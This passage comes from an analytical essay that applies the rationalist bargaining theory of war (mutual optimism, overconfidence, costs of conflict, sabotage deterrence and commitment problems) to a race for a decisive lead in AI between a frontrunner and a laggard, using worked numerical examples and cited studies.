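If the frontrunner thinks there is a 40% chance that the laggard is strong, the low offer is worth 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.87 on average, which is better than the 0.85 from the generous offer. So even though neither side is biased or foolish, the frontrunner should make the low offer and accept a 40% risk of a fight that both sides would have preferred to avoid. It should make the generous offer only if it thinks the laggard is more likely to be strong than weak.

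Fey and Ramsay anticipated this kind of example. Once the laggard refuses, the frontrunner knows that it is strong and would gladly raise its offer. The two sides fight only because the rules forbid a second offer, and by then only one of them is still optimistic. Fey and Ramsay argue that if the two sides had a hotline, one of them would use it to avoid the fight.

Slantchev and Tarar answer that a refusal may not fully reveal the laggard's strength. If the laggard could have any of three strengths, turning down the lowest offer rules out only the weakest, so the frontrunner may sensibly try another low offer. They also show that if a satisfied side could always prevent a war by reopening the talks, it would never concede anything, because it could keep its rival negotiating forever. Real crises have deadlines because a dissatisfied state can lose patience.

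Slantchev and Tarar's side of this argument seems to fit AI better. Either side can keep racing without the other's consent, so a model in which one side can unilaterally impose a settlement doesn't fit very well. "Mutual" is somewhat inaccurate for their own example, though, since only the frontrunner in it is uncertain. But part of the original point still holds. A laggard that holds out against a much stronger rival may know something the frontrunner doesn't, so the frontrunner should lower its estimate of its chance of winning at least a little. How much depends on whether a weak laggard would also hold out, bluffing to get better terms.

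Neither side of the dispute explains why a frontrunner would refuse to make any offer at all. In the offer game, a frontrunner always does better by making an offer that at least a weak laggard would accept than by making no serious offer. Rational optimism can therefore explain a stingy offer that the laggard rejects, but a frontrunner that makes no offer must have some other reason, possibly that its confidence isn't rational.

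### Positive illusions

Psychologists use the term *positive illusions* for people's tendency to exaggerate their abilities, their control over events and their future prospects. The political scientist Dominic Johnson has argued for two decades that these illusions help cause wars. His book *Overconfidence and War* compares the crises that led to the First World War and the Vietnam War with two that didn't lead to war, Munich and the Cuban missile crisis. He finds that positive illusions fed the decisions for war, and that weaker illusions may have helped leaders find peaceful solutions in the other two. The comparison with peaceful crises is useful, but four cases can't show how often overconfidence determines whether a crisis leads to war.

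Johnson returned to the argument after Russia invaded Ukraine. *The War Puzzle Revisited* (2023), his commentary for RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, notes that Russia failed to seize Kyiv and underestimated both Ukrainian resistance and foreign support. It also cites the political scientist Stephen Van Evera, who concluded that some false optimism about relative power preceded every major war since 1740. That finding covers only wars, and false optimism may have been just as common before crises that ended peacefully.

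States that start wars often lose them, which also suggests overconfidence. *Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) cites research showing that these states have lost between a quarter and a half of the wars they began since 1500, and most of those they began since 1945. But losing doesn't prove that a state was overconfident, because a state with a 40% chance of winning might reasonably fight if the alternative was bad enough.

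People also tend to give more weight to bad news than to equally important good news. Johnson argues in the RSIS commentary that this bias is compatible with overconfidence, because states overrate both their own abilities and the threats that others pose. A frontrunner in AI could exaggerate both its own ability to stay ahead and what a rival would do with a share of the technology, and either mistake would make sharing look worse.

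### A wargame and a simulation

Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues tested the link between confidence and aggression in *Overconfidence in wargames* (2006) by having people play a simulated international conflict. They found that players tended to overestimate how well they would do.

The more overconfident players were also more likely to make unprovoked attacks on their opponents. But men were more overconfident than women and also more likely to attack, so some other difference between the sexes may have caused both.

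The wargame is fairly good evidence that people overrate themselves in an unfamiliar contest, and weaker evidence that this makes them attack. A contest for a decisive lead in AI would also be unfamiliar to everyone. But a government has advisers and intelligence agencies that a player in a game lacks, and a company has investors who might question its leader's judgment. These people could correct a leader's illusions or reinforce them, and an experiment on individuals can't show which.

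*Fortune Favours the Bold* offers an explanation for why overconfidence persists despite the harm it does, based on a computer simulation of 50 states on a grid of 900 provinces. On each turn, a state attacks the neighbour it is most likely to beat, provided it thinks the odds are better than even. The winner takes a province from the loser.

Each state also has a confidence factor. A state with a factor of 2 believes it has twice the resources it really has, and a state with a factor of 1 judges its resources correctly. The median factor at the start is 1. The factor affects only the decision to attack, and real resources determine the odds of winning. States see their rivals' true strength, so nobody gains by bluffing.

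The overconfident states usually took over, although Johnson and colleagues had expected them to die out because they fight extra wars against stronger opponents. When the researchers varied the size of the grid, the number of states and other settings, the median factor at the end of the simulation was above 1 every time and averaged about 1.6. However, extremely overconfident states did badly.

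One reason is what Johnson and colleagues call the lottery effect. An overconfident state enters more wars, which is like buying more lottery tickets. Many such states overreach and disappear, but a few win several wars in a row, and their larger territory makes the next victory easier. Overconfident states also tend to attack the same weak neighbour at the same time, which forces it to divide its defences.

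The advantage of overconfidence shrinks as war uses up more resources, and Johnson and colleagues don't claim that it still exists today. The simulation shows that under some conditions, states that attack more often outlast states that attack less often. But the simulated states can't make deals, so it doesn't show whether any of them would have done better by bargaining.

The simulation is more useful as a warning about whoever wins. If success depends partly on making many risky bets, the winner will probably be an actor that makes too many of them. An AI company might take the lead by spending heavily when its competitors held back. Its success would be some evidence of good judgement, but an overconfident company that got lucky would have the same record. The comparison fits companies better than governments, because companies fail and replace each other much more often than states.

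### Judging a lead in AI

The two sides can easily disagree about who is ahead in AI. Delaney points out that satellites can help a state estimate the size of a rival's data centres, much as they help it count tanks, but they can't show which algorithms run inside. If developers keep their best models for internal use, a rival that judges them by their public products will underestimate them. Spies can supply some of the missing information, but a frontrunner has the same difficulty judging a laggard. It knows all about its own secret models and little about anyone else's, so it may overestimate its lead.

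A frontrunner that really is far ahead may also be unable to prove it. Suppose it has a model that can break into the laggard's military networks. If it demonstrates this, the laggard will fix the weakness. If it explains how it trained the model, the laggard may be able to copy it. If it does neither, the laggard may go on believing that it has a 0.20 chance of winning when its real chance is 0.10, and the deal fails because of the laggard's optimism rather than the frontrunner's. The frontrunner could instead publish the model's solution to a famous mathematical problem, which would be good evidence of the model's abilities and reveal much less about how to build it, but would be weak evidence that the model could win a war.

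Delaney thinks more shared knowledge of what the leading models can do would probably reduce the risk of war, but warns that it could backfire. A laggard that discovers how far behind it is might become more willing to compromise, or it might become frightened enough to attack.

Even with perfect information about each other's models, the two sides could disagree about how much strategic advantage those models would give. Delaney puts the chance that a country which alone developed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would gain a decisive strategic advantage at more than 50%. A reader who had also investigated the question replied that the chance was below 10%, partly because it would be hard to remove a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Nobody has seen superintelligence, so the two sides could easily continue to disagree however much they inspected each other's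 models. This looks like the difference in starting beliefs that can make Fey and Ramsay's result fail.

The choice of advisers can bias a leader's estimate of the chance of winning even when the advisers themselves are unbiased. Suppose a frontrunner has a 0.70 chance, and its five advisers put it at 0.50, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. Their average is correct, but if the leader promotes the two most confident advisers and listens only to them, the leader's estimate will be 0.85. The frontrunner then demands at least a 0.80 share of power. The laggard, which correctly puts its own chance of winning at 0.30, will concede at most 0.75, so the deal fails.

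People working on an AI project might be overconfident about winning, partly because those who doubt that it can win are less likely to join and those who lose faith in it can leave. The head of a company also has to persuade investors that it will succeed, and a government official may get a larger budget by promising that the country can stay ahead.

The recent record of AI forecasts might seem to show that the confident people were right. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and the error was slight. What they predicted within six months generally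 took six to 18.

Some forecasts badly underestimated AI progress. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics in about 2054. By Todd's account, it did so in September 2026. Todd was more bullish than most, but he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

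*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, was at the other extreme. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted, and later raised the estimate to about 75%. But the scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

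A company leader could reasonably take this as a reason to trust insiders over outsiders about how fast AI will improve. It is a much weaker reason to trust insiders about the size of a lead, because the forecasts Todd scored were mostly about how good AI would become, whoever built it. Someone can predict that correctly and still misjudge how quickly a rival will follow, as many American officials did with the atomic bomb. If people generally expect AI to progress too slowly, a frontrunner may well underestimate how fast a laggard's AI will improve.

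Even company leaders' slight optimism could matter a great deal when a lead is short. Suppose a company expects to have a decisive system in six months and thinks a rival will need a year to reproduce its methods. If the system takes 18 months instead, which is within the range Todd found, the rival will have had six months to use those methods before the system is ready.

The scoring should also worry laggards. A government that shared the outsiders' expectations would have thought it had far more time to catch up than it did, and so would have overrated its chances. The laggard's overconfidence can block a deal as easily as the frontrunner's, and if the frontrunner's true chance of winning is 0.90, the laggard has much more room to overestimate itself.

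A frontrunner that is unsure whether it or the laggard has misjudged who would win can learn something by making an offer, because a refusal is at least some evidence that the laggard is strong. If the frontrunner refuses to bargain, it gives up that evidence. A deal can also remain possible despite larger misjudgments when both sides would lose more from a conflict. If fighting would destroy 0.15 of the value at stake for each side instead of 0.05, their estimates of the frontrunner's chance of winning could differ by as much as 0.30 and still leave room for a deal, provided that the decision-makers take those losses into account.

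## Why the costs of conflict look small to a leader

A loss affects the frontrunner's decision only if the people deciding take it into account. In the worked case, the frontrunner would lose 0.05 of everything at stake in a fight. A leader who puts that loss at 0.01 will demand a larger share, possibly more than the laggard will concede. That estimate may be mistaken, but some leaders really would lose very little.

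### What a conflict costs

War kills people and destroys things the winner would have liked to keep. Sabotage can do a lot of damage without a war. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) reviews the debate over whether states would launch cyberattacks on a rival's AI data centres, or even physically strike the computing and power infrastructure that AI training needs.

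Refusing to share power has costs even if nobody attacks. Both sides pay to develop the same technology separately and to guard it from each other, and they may give up trade that would have made both richer. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by betraying the other even though both would be better off if they cooperated. In the model, cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the two sides end up sabotaging each other.

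A frontrunner that rushes may also reduce what it gains from AI. RAND (2026), an American policy research organisation, argues in a paper on national competition over AI that the technology's value will depend on how much of its benefit remains after accidents, misuse and wider disruption.

A cost of conflict counts in favour of a deal only if the deal would avoid it. If the frontrunner would build the same data centres with or without a deal, their price is no reason to make one.

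Some costs fall on people outside the contest. Suppose a race does 0.05 of damage to each side and another 0.10 to countries not taking part. Self-interested racers will ignore the 0.10, however unfair this is to the bystanders. But dangers that threaten everyone also threaten the frontrunner. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn the United States that by racing it could be overtaken, start a war or help cause humanity to lose control of AI. A leader who leaves out loss of control because it threatens the whole world undercounts the frontrunner's own losses. When Root adds accumulating dangers of this sort to the model, cooperation becomes possible.

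### How a low estimate affects the demand

The laggard in the worked case insists on a share of at least 0.05. What the frontrunner demands depends on its own estimates.

| Frontrunner's estimate of its chance | Cost it counts | Share it demands | Left for the laggard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

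The laggard can accept the first three demands but not the last. When the frontrunner counts the cost as 0.01, its demand rises by only 0.04. A deal remains possible if the frontrunner judges its chances correctly, and fails only when a low estimate of the costs is combined with mutual optimism.

### Expecting a quick win

A leader may expect to win before the rival can do much damage, or without any violence. Recent progress in AI hacking makes this easier to imagine. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. It was AISI's hardest test of whether AI could break into a well-defended system, and AISI had not deliberately planted a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the two newer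 models succeeded without human help in every run they completed.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median cost of a successful run fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute's chief executive had expected the test to last much longer. A model first beat an earlier, weakly defended network only in April.

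An attack that looks impossible with one generation of models can look easy with the next. This is good evidence that leaders' estimates of what is easy can go out of date within months, but much weaker evidence that they could easily win a war. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Breaking into one company's network is also much easier than disarming a country, especially one with nuclear weapons.

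The same progress can help a laggard. In September 2026, an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argued that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that by November the centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, and that cheap, capable open models had helped to lower attackers' costs. A laggard may therefore be able to do harm without matching the frontrunner's best model. These attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, though, so they don't show that a laggard could get into well-defended military systems.

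A small misjudgement about how often attempts at a quick victory fail can greatly change the expected cost. Suppose a failed attempt would lead to a long war that cost the frontrunner 0.20. A leader who puts the chance of this at 5% expects a cost of 0.01, while one who puts it at 25% expects 0.05. Nobody has fought a war using superintelligence, so there is little evidence for either estimate. Rendall and colleagues add that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked it. A frontrunner might be in that position just when victory looked easiest.

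### When other people pay

If a fight would cost a country 0.05 and its leader personally bears a fifth of that, the leader has a selfish reason to count only 0.01. That estimate is correct for the leader, but the citizens should object to it. Similarly, if a company refuses to share control of its models and a foreign government responds with cyberattacks on banks and hospitals, the company's owners may gain from the refusal while bearing almost none of the harm.

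Such costs can still reach the people who meant to avoid them. As Rendall and colleagues point out, a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, and an AI race would make a war there more likely. The people of Taiwan would suffer first, but an American company might also lose the chips its lead depended on, a risk that even a leader with no concern for anyone in Taiwan would have to consider.

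### A prize that dwarfs the cost

A very large prize makes almost any fixed cost look small. Patell and Guest point out that if AI brings enormous economic growth, sums that seem huge today could seem trivial.

The losses from a conflict look smaller to a more patient leader. Suppose winning brings the same benefit every year forever, and the loss from a conflict equals one year's benefit. A leader who discounts future benefits at 5% a year values the whole stream at 20 years' worth, so the loss is one-twentieth of the prize. A leader who discounts at 1% values the stream at 100 years' worth, so the same loss is only one-hundredth of the prize.

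The patient leader is right so far, but might draw the wrong conclusion. One hundredth of such a prize is still a full year of benefits, which a deal would save. A leader who would get 0.94 either way would be foolish to fight first and lose that year of benefits.

Temporary losses look small next to a prize that lasts a long time, but a 5% chance of losing everything for good reduces the frontrunner's expected winnings by 5%, however long they would have lasted. The prize may also be temporary. If the lead disappears after ten years, a conflict that wipes out one year's benefits takes away a tenth of the prize, even for a leader who values future benefits as much as present ones.

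A vast prize makes the laggard's costs look small too. If both sides count their costs as 0.01, the bargaining range is only 0.02 wide, and a slight disagreement about who would win is enough to eliminate it. Discounting costs this way is therefore more dangerous than it looks, even though it doesn't require either side to make a mistake. A frontrunner that thinks the future is worth a war should expect its rival to think so too. Patell and Guest suggest that a government afraid for its country's survival might accept the risk of nuclear war.

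### Getting through the dangerous period

A leader may also think the danger is temporary, because rivals can attack the data centres while the lead is incomplete but can't do much once it is decisive. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that rivals trying to prevent a decisive advantage would have to attack before the frontrunner had it, since an advantage they could still deter wouldn't be decisive. They might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of avoiding nuclear retaliation.

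A frontrunner that had come through this period safely could correctly expect little further harm from refusing to share power. Before then, it has to count the danger in full. A leader who says "we only have to hold out for another year" still has to count the danger of that year.

*The Manhattan Trap* allows that a frontrunner could race without much risk of war if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence could do, didn't know about the project, or believed they could still win. None of these exceptions is very reassuring to a confident frontrunner. The idea of superintelligence is widely known, the data centres are probably too large to hide, and a rival that reasonably expects to win isn't far behind.

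The danger of war may also continue after the frontrunner has established its lead. In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. But they think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The frontrunner might attack because it fears that a laggard is about to catch up. A leader who refuses to share power and expects peace after winning would then be overlooking the risk of a war to keep the lead.

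### Threats of sabotage

A laggard can try to raise the frontrunner's cost of conflict. The frontrunner that demands 0.98 of everything at stake would settle for 0.95, and leave the laggard its 0.05, if it counted that cost as 0.04 instead of 0.01. A threat could add the extra 0.03, but if the frontrunner sees only a one in ten chance that the laggard will carry it out, the threatened damage has to be ten times as large, or 0.30 of everything at stake.

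In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to make such threats. They call the result *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could start a nuclear war without being destroyed itself. If one state sought sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the effort, whether by secretly degrading its training runs or, at the extreme, by physically damaging its data centres. Rivals would have a reason to act whether or not they expected the frontrunner to control its AI, since either outcome could threaten their survival.

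Sabotage has an advantage over other threats because it damages the AI project itself, so the people running the project can't easily leave soldiers or foreigners to suffer the harm. It could also delay the project, making the frontrunner less likely to win and further reducing what it demands.

Critics mostly doubt that the frontrunner would believe the threat. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes deterrence as attaching a penalty to an action to make it less attractive. This requires a clear red line and a credible commitment to respond when someone crosses it, and MIRI finds that MAIM in its current form doesn't meet the conditions for stable deterrence. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that nuclear deterrence, by contrast, has a clear red line, and that a country can see the missiles coming.

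RAND's Michael Mazarr thinks AI has no such obvious threshold. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he adds that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. And a frontrunner that reached superintelligence quickly might be able to block the attack altogether, so the threat could fail against the kind of frontrunner it was meant to restrain.

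Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) maintain that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage, though they think stability depends on having the right measures in place. They may well be right about the temptation to attack, but a threat only works if the frontrunner believes it beforehand. A laggard could be desperate enough to attack a frontrunner that had never taken the threat seriously. Both would then suffer from the conflict, and the frontrunner would never have lowered its demand to avoid it.

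Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at one extreme of expert opinion on how likely preventive war is, and Burdette and Demelash at the other. Rendall and colleagues give reasons on both sides. Policymakers who have never seen superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with another nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a laggard might do the same if it could see the frontrunner's AI rapidly improving itself.

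A frontrunner may therefore be right to expect little resistance today, but only because its rivals' leaders don't yet believe in superintelligence. In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) sums up RAND's answer to whether the race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". He sees a dilemma for anyone who wants governments to understand the technology, because that understanding might make them more willing to attack. A president who keeps saying that whoever wins AI wins is helping to convince rival leaders that AI is powerful.

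Even an unlikely war can mean a large expected loss. If a war would make the frontrunner lose half of everything at stake, a 2% chance of war is enough to account for the whole 0.01, and a 10% chance would make the expected loss 0.05. The experts could easily disagree that much about how likely war is.

### Mazarr's case for restraint and resilience

Mazarr also worries that threats of sabotage would themselves make war more likely. Each side would watch for signs that the other was about to cross a line that nobody could locate, and might attack because of a false alarm. In Mazarr's view, nuclear peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM depends on a standing threat to attack first.

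A threat that makes conflict worse for both sides widens the bargaining range, which counts in favour of MAIM. But Fearon assumes in his formulas that fighting starts only when the sides fail to agree, and a false alarm could start a war while they are still negotiating.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, although such promises wouldn't be enough alone. The United States would also gather better intelligence, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and make its data centres and society harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making AI infrastructure more resilient.

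A frontrunner with well-protected data centres has less to fear from a laggard's sabotage, so it can demand more when bargaining. But if the laggard is resilient too, it can survive an attack and retaliate, so conflict would still be very damaging for the frontrunner. A policy that protected only the frontrunner might therefore avert a preventive attack but also make power-sharing less likely.

Mazarr's optimism about avoiding war depends on a forecast that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. The rapid progress on AISI's test fits the prediction of different speeds better than the prediction of small steps. Mazarr also reports that neither country seems to be acting as though a decisive moment were near. Chinese experts mostly see a gradual contest, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

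If gradual AI progress keeps the risk of war low, a frontrunner can reasonably expect that refusing to share power won't provoke an attack. But it should also expect to gain less, because on a gradual path there is no single moment at which anyone could take control of everything. A leader can't count on both the low risk of war that comes with gradual progress and the decisive victory that would come from a sudden leap.

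## Why promises to share are hard to believe

A frontrunner and a laggard could agree about who would win, account for every loss, and find a division of the future that suits them both, and still fail to make a deal. The deal would have to last for years, and during that time one of them may come to do better by breaking it. Fearon calls this a *commitment problem*.

In a contest over AI, both sides struggle to make believable promises. The frontrunner can't guarantee that it will keep a promise to share, because it will be stronger later and may not need anybody's agreement. The laggard can't credibly promise not to use the power it receives to catch up, so even a frontrunner that wants to share has a reason to refuse.

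### A fight over ten periods

Powell finds one mechanism behind several theories of preventive wars, long civil wars and coups. Two parties are dividing a continuing flow of benefits, such as a country's income. Either can use force to try to take all of it, but fighting destroys part of it. Neither can commit to a future division, so if the balance of power shifts far and fast enough, the declining side fights before it gets weaker.

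Suppose the prize is worth 1 in each of ten periods. A fight in the first period would destroy a fifth of the prize in every period, leaving the winner with 0.8 a period, or 8 in total. The laggard would win that fight with probability 0.4. From the second period on, the frontrunner's AI would be so much better that the laggard's chance of winning a fight would be only 0.05.

1. By fighting at once, the laggard expects 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 and the frontrunner expects 0.6 × 8 = 4.8.
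2. Both would do better with a lasting deal that gave the laggard anything between 0.32 and 0.52 a period. At 0.42, the laggard would get 4.2 in total and the frontrunner 5.8.
3. After the first period, a fight is worth only 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 a period to the laggard. The frontrunner can then cut the laggard's share from 0.42 to 0.04, and the laggard will gain nothing by resisting.
4. The laggard can see this coming. Even if the frontrunner hands over the whole of the first prize, the laggard can count on only 0.04 in each of the other nine periods, which makes 1.36 in total.
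5. Since 1.36 is less than 3.2, the laggard fights.

The frontrunner and the laggard fight even though neither has misjudged anything and both lose by fighting. The frontrunner would give up the right to cut the laggard's share if it could. But once it is stronger, it will gain an extra 0.38 per period by cutting that share, and no court can stop it.

The figure of 1.36 assumes that the frontrunner makes the later offers and the laggard can only accept them or fight. Powell uses a more generous limit, which is everything the frontrunner couldn't get by force. The frontrunner could later expect 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 a period from a fight, so it might concede up to 0.24. The laggard would then get 3.16 in total, still slightly less than 3.2. If the laggard's later chance of winning were 0.06 instead of 0.05, this limit would just allow a deal, but the laggard would have to get the maximum in every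 later period, which seems unlikely for the weaker side.

The laggard fights only because it is still fairly dangerous. If its current chance of winning were below 0.17, a fight would be worth less to it than 1.36, and the frontrunner could secure peace without needing it to believe a promise. The problem is worst when a laggard can still do serious harm but expects to lose that ability soon.

A frontrunner in this position may see little point in making an offer. If the laggard will disregard any promise about later periods, negotiating mostly gives the laggard time to prepare an attack. The frontrunner might do better to hide its progress and get through the first period as fast as it can.

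### Slower shifts and repeated fights

The speed of the change matters as much as its size. Suppose the laggard's chance falls from 0.40 to 0.31, then to 0.20, then to 0.05. The frontrunner can hand over nearly the whole prize in each of the first three periods and 0.04 in each period after that. This adds up to 3.2, so the laggard does as well as it would by fighting at the start. The frontrunner has reason to make each transfer because the alternative is a fight, and it keeps 6.8 instead of the 4.8 it expected from fighting.

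The example shows why a gradual lead is easier to bargain over than a sudden one, though few governments would give a rival nearly everything for three periods. In an experiment on bargaining while power shifts, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) found that high fighting costs almost eliminated these wars when the rising side's first offer was large enough.

In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006) object that this explanation of war is incomplete because it doesn't specify how fighting solves the commitment problem. In the ten-period example, one fight removes one side for good. But sabotaging a data centre might only delay the frontrunner by a year, after which the laggard would face the same problem with an angrier rival. Sabotage is therefore worth less to the laggard than the 3.2 in the example, which makes an attack less likely but doesn't make the frontrunner's promises easier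 to believe.

### What the laggard can't promise

One remedy is for the frontrunner to hand over power as well as money, so that the laggard can defend its share. A laggard that kept a 0.4 chance of winning could always expect 0.32 a period from a fight, so the frontrunner would have no reason to offer it less. Sharing benefits alone doesn't give the laggard this protection, because the frontrunner can stop the benefits whenever it likes.

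But the laggard could also use its new power to demand more. Suppose a well-meaning frontrunner wants the laggard to have 0.30 a period and gives it advanced models and a large supply of chips to guarantee it. The laggard uses them to improve its own AI, which raises its chance of winning a fight to 0.6. It can now expect 0.48 a period from fighting, so the frontrunner has to give it at least that much to avoid a fight. If the laggard makes the offers, it can demand as much as 0.68, because the frontrunner expects only 0.32 from a fight.

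The laggard may have been sincere when it promised to be content with 0.30. But its later leaders will have more power than the ones who made the promise, and they may see no reason to keep that promise. Even a frontrunner that isn't greedy may worry about this, because it may think the laggard would treat its own citizens badly or be careless with dangerous AI.

States have had the same difficulty with land. Powell gives the examples of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in 1967, which states bargained over and which were also sources of military power. Fearon showed in 1996 that, at least in a simple model, states never fight over such places if small concessions change the odds of winning a war only slightly, even though each concession makes the next demand harder to refuse. The rising side asks for a little at a time and always leaves the other just as well off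 as it would be if it fought.

That won't reassure a frontrunner much, because the side making the concessions gets no more from this peace than it would have got from a war. A concession is more dangerous if it suddenly changes the odds of winning, as giving up a mountain pass might. By Powell's formula, if fighting destroys a fifth of the prize, a single concession would have to raise the rival's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points to make a fight certain. He thinks territorial concessions are rather unlikely to cause jumps that large.

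Sudden shifts in the balance of power seem more plausible for AI. A copy of the frontrunner's best model might be enough to cause one if the laggard already had the chips to run it, and the frontrunner couldn't take the copy back. Giving the laggard a few chips at a time, or access to a model on the frontrunner's own servers, would change the balance more slowly. So the danger of being overtaken is a good reason to refuse some kinds of power-sharing, but a weaker reason to refuse all of them. A frontrunner could share power in small steps and stop if the laggard began to break its side of the deal.

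Sharing power also means living with an armed rival, and guarding against one can be expensive. In a 1953 letter that Powell quotes, President Eisenhower thought the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but feared that the cost of doing so indefinitely would lead either to war or to some form of dictatorship. If the frontrunner in the ten-period example already had its 0.95 chance of winning in the first period, a fight would be worth 0.76 a period to it, and peace would be worth 0.96 minus whatever it spent on guarding itself. It would therefore do better to attack if guarding itself cost more than 0.20 a period. An agreement to disarm would save both sides money, but each would have to believe that the other was really disarming.

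### Promises between factions

The same problem can arise inside the frontrunner's own country. Powell describes a governing faction that prefers war because winning would help it stay in office. Suppose the faction gets nine tenths of whatever the country has when in office and one tenth when out of office. The country has a 0.9 chance of winning a fight that would destroy a tenth of the prize. Fighting is therefore worth 0.81 of the prize to the country, while a settlement could give it up to 0.91.

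If the faction has a 50% chance of staying in office after a settlement, it expects about 0.46 from the best settlement available. If victory would raise that chance to 90%, it expects about 0.66 from fighting, even though fighting leaves the country as a whole worse off. The opposition could promise the faction a comfortable share after it leaves office, but once the opposition governed, it would have no reason to keep that promise.

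AI makes this case more worrying because a faction that controlled a decisive lead might never have to leave office. Its members might refuse a deal that was good for their country simply because it would leave them open to being replaced.

### Experiments and a war

*Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek, 2015) tested in the laboratory whether people behave as the theory predicts. A commitment problem sharply increased the number of conflicts. Players' private information made no significant difference when power was shifting.

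Seventy Harvard students played in randomly matched pairs for a prize of ten points, at 50 cents a point. A fight cost each player two points. In the first stage, the players were equally strong, and a fight would give each of them five points before costs. In the second, player A became stronger, and a fight would give A seven points and B three. A proposed a division in the first stage, and B could accept it or fight. In some rounds, the computer held A to that proposal, and in the others, A could change it in the second stage.

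B could get three points by fighting immediately, but only one by waiting and fighting later. Without enforcement, A had no reason to leave B much more than one point, so B should have fought immediately every time.

Quek's thesis, *Rationalist Causes of War* (2013), reports that players fought in 59% of games when the computer didn't enforce agreements and 20% when it did. After five rounds, he switched the rules, and fighting rose from 22% to 67% of games among players who lost enforcement and fell from 63% to 25% among those who gained it. When a player accepted a proposal that the computer wouldn't enforce, the other player went back on it 93% of the time.

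This is good evidence that people break unenforced promises when they become stronger, and that others expect them to. But in about four games out of ten, the players avoided a fight that the theory predicted. The players also could not build a reputation, because they never met the same opponent twice in a set of rounds. That would be a serious weakness in a test of ordinary diplomacy, but it matters less here because a frontrunner with a decisive lead might not care what its rivals thought of it.

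The result on private information is less informative because players knew how strong both sides were. They were unsure only of what a fight would cost their opponent, and only within a narrow range. The experiment therefore doesn't show that overconfidence about winning is harmless.

Quek also looked for the same reasoning in the records of Japan's top-level meetings before the attack on Pearl Harbor. According to the supplement to *Rationalist Experiments on War*, the leaders discussed no specific plan to attack the United States at their July 1941 conference. The United States began a total oil embargo in August, and at the September conference the leaders repeatedly argued that Japan should fight soon because it was growing weaker. One official expected the fuel stockpile to run out by the following June or July. Briefing papers for the meeting warned that if Japan made concessions, the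 United States would grow stronger and demand more.

This case shows leaders using the argument themselves. They also cared about the speed of Japan's decline, which Quek's model had left out. The case can't show how often the mechanism causes wars, because Quek chose it for its sudden shift in power and unusually good records.

A laggard that thought advanced chips would decide its future might see a chip embargo much as Japan saw the oil embargo. The comparison is weaker if the laggard can make its own chips, because Japan could not make its own oil.

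### Why a frontrunner's present behaviour is weak evidence

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could make a promise of restraint believable. They use *trampling* to mean breaking that promise by threatening another country's survival. A promise not to trample is smaller than a promise to share power, because a country can survive and still have no say in anything. Rivals who can't believe a promise not to trample therefore have little reason to believe a promise to share power.

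The *power shift problem* is that a frontrunner has to reassure others about how it would act in a situation nobody has seen. The United States may treat a rival well today because other countries can punish it if it doesn't. The rival can learn little from this about how the United States would act if other countries could no longer punish it.

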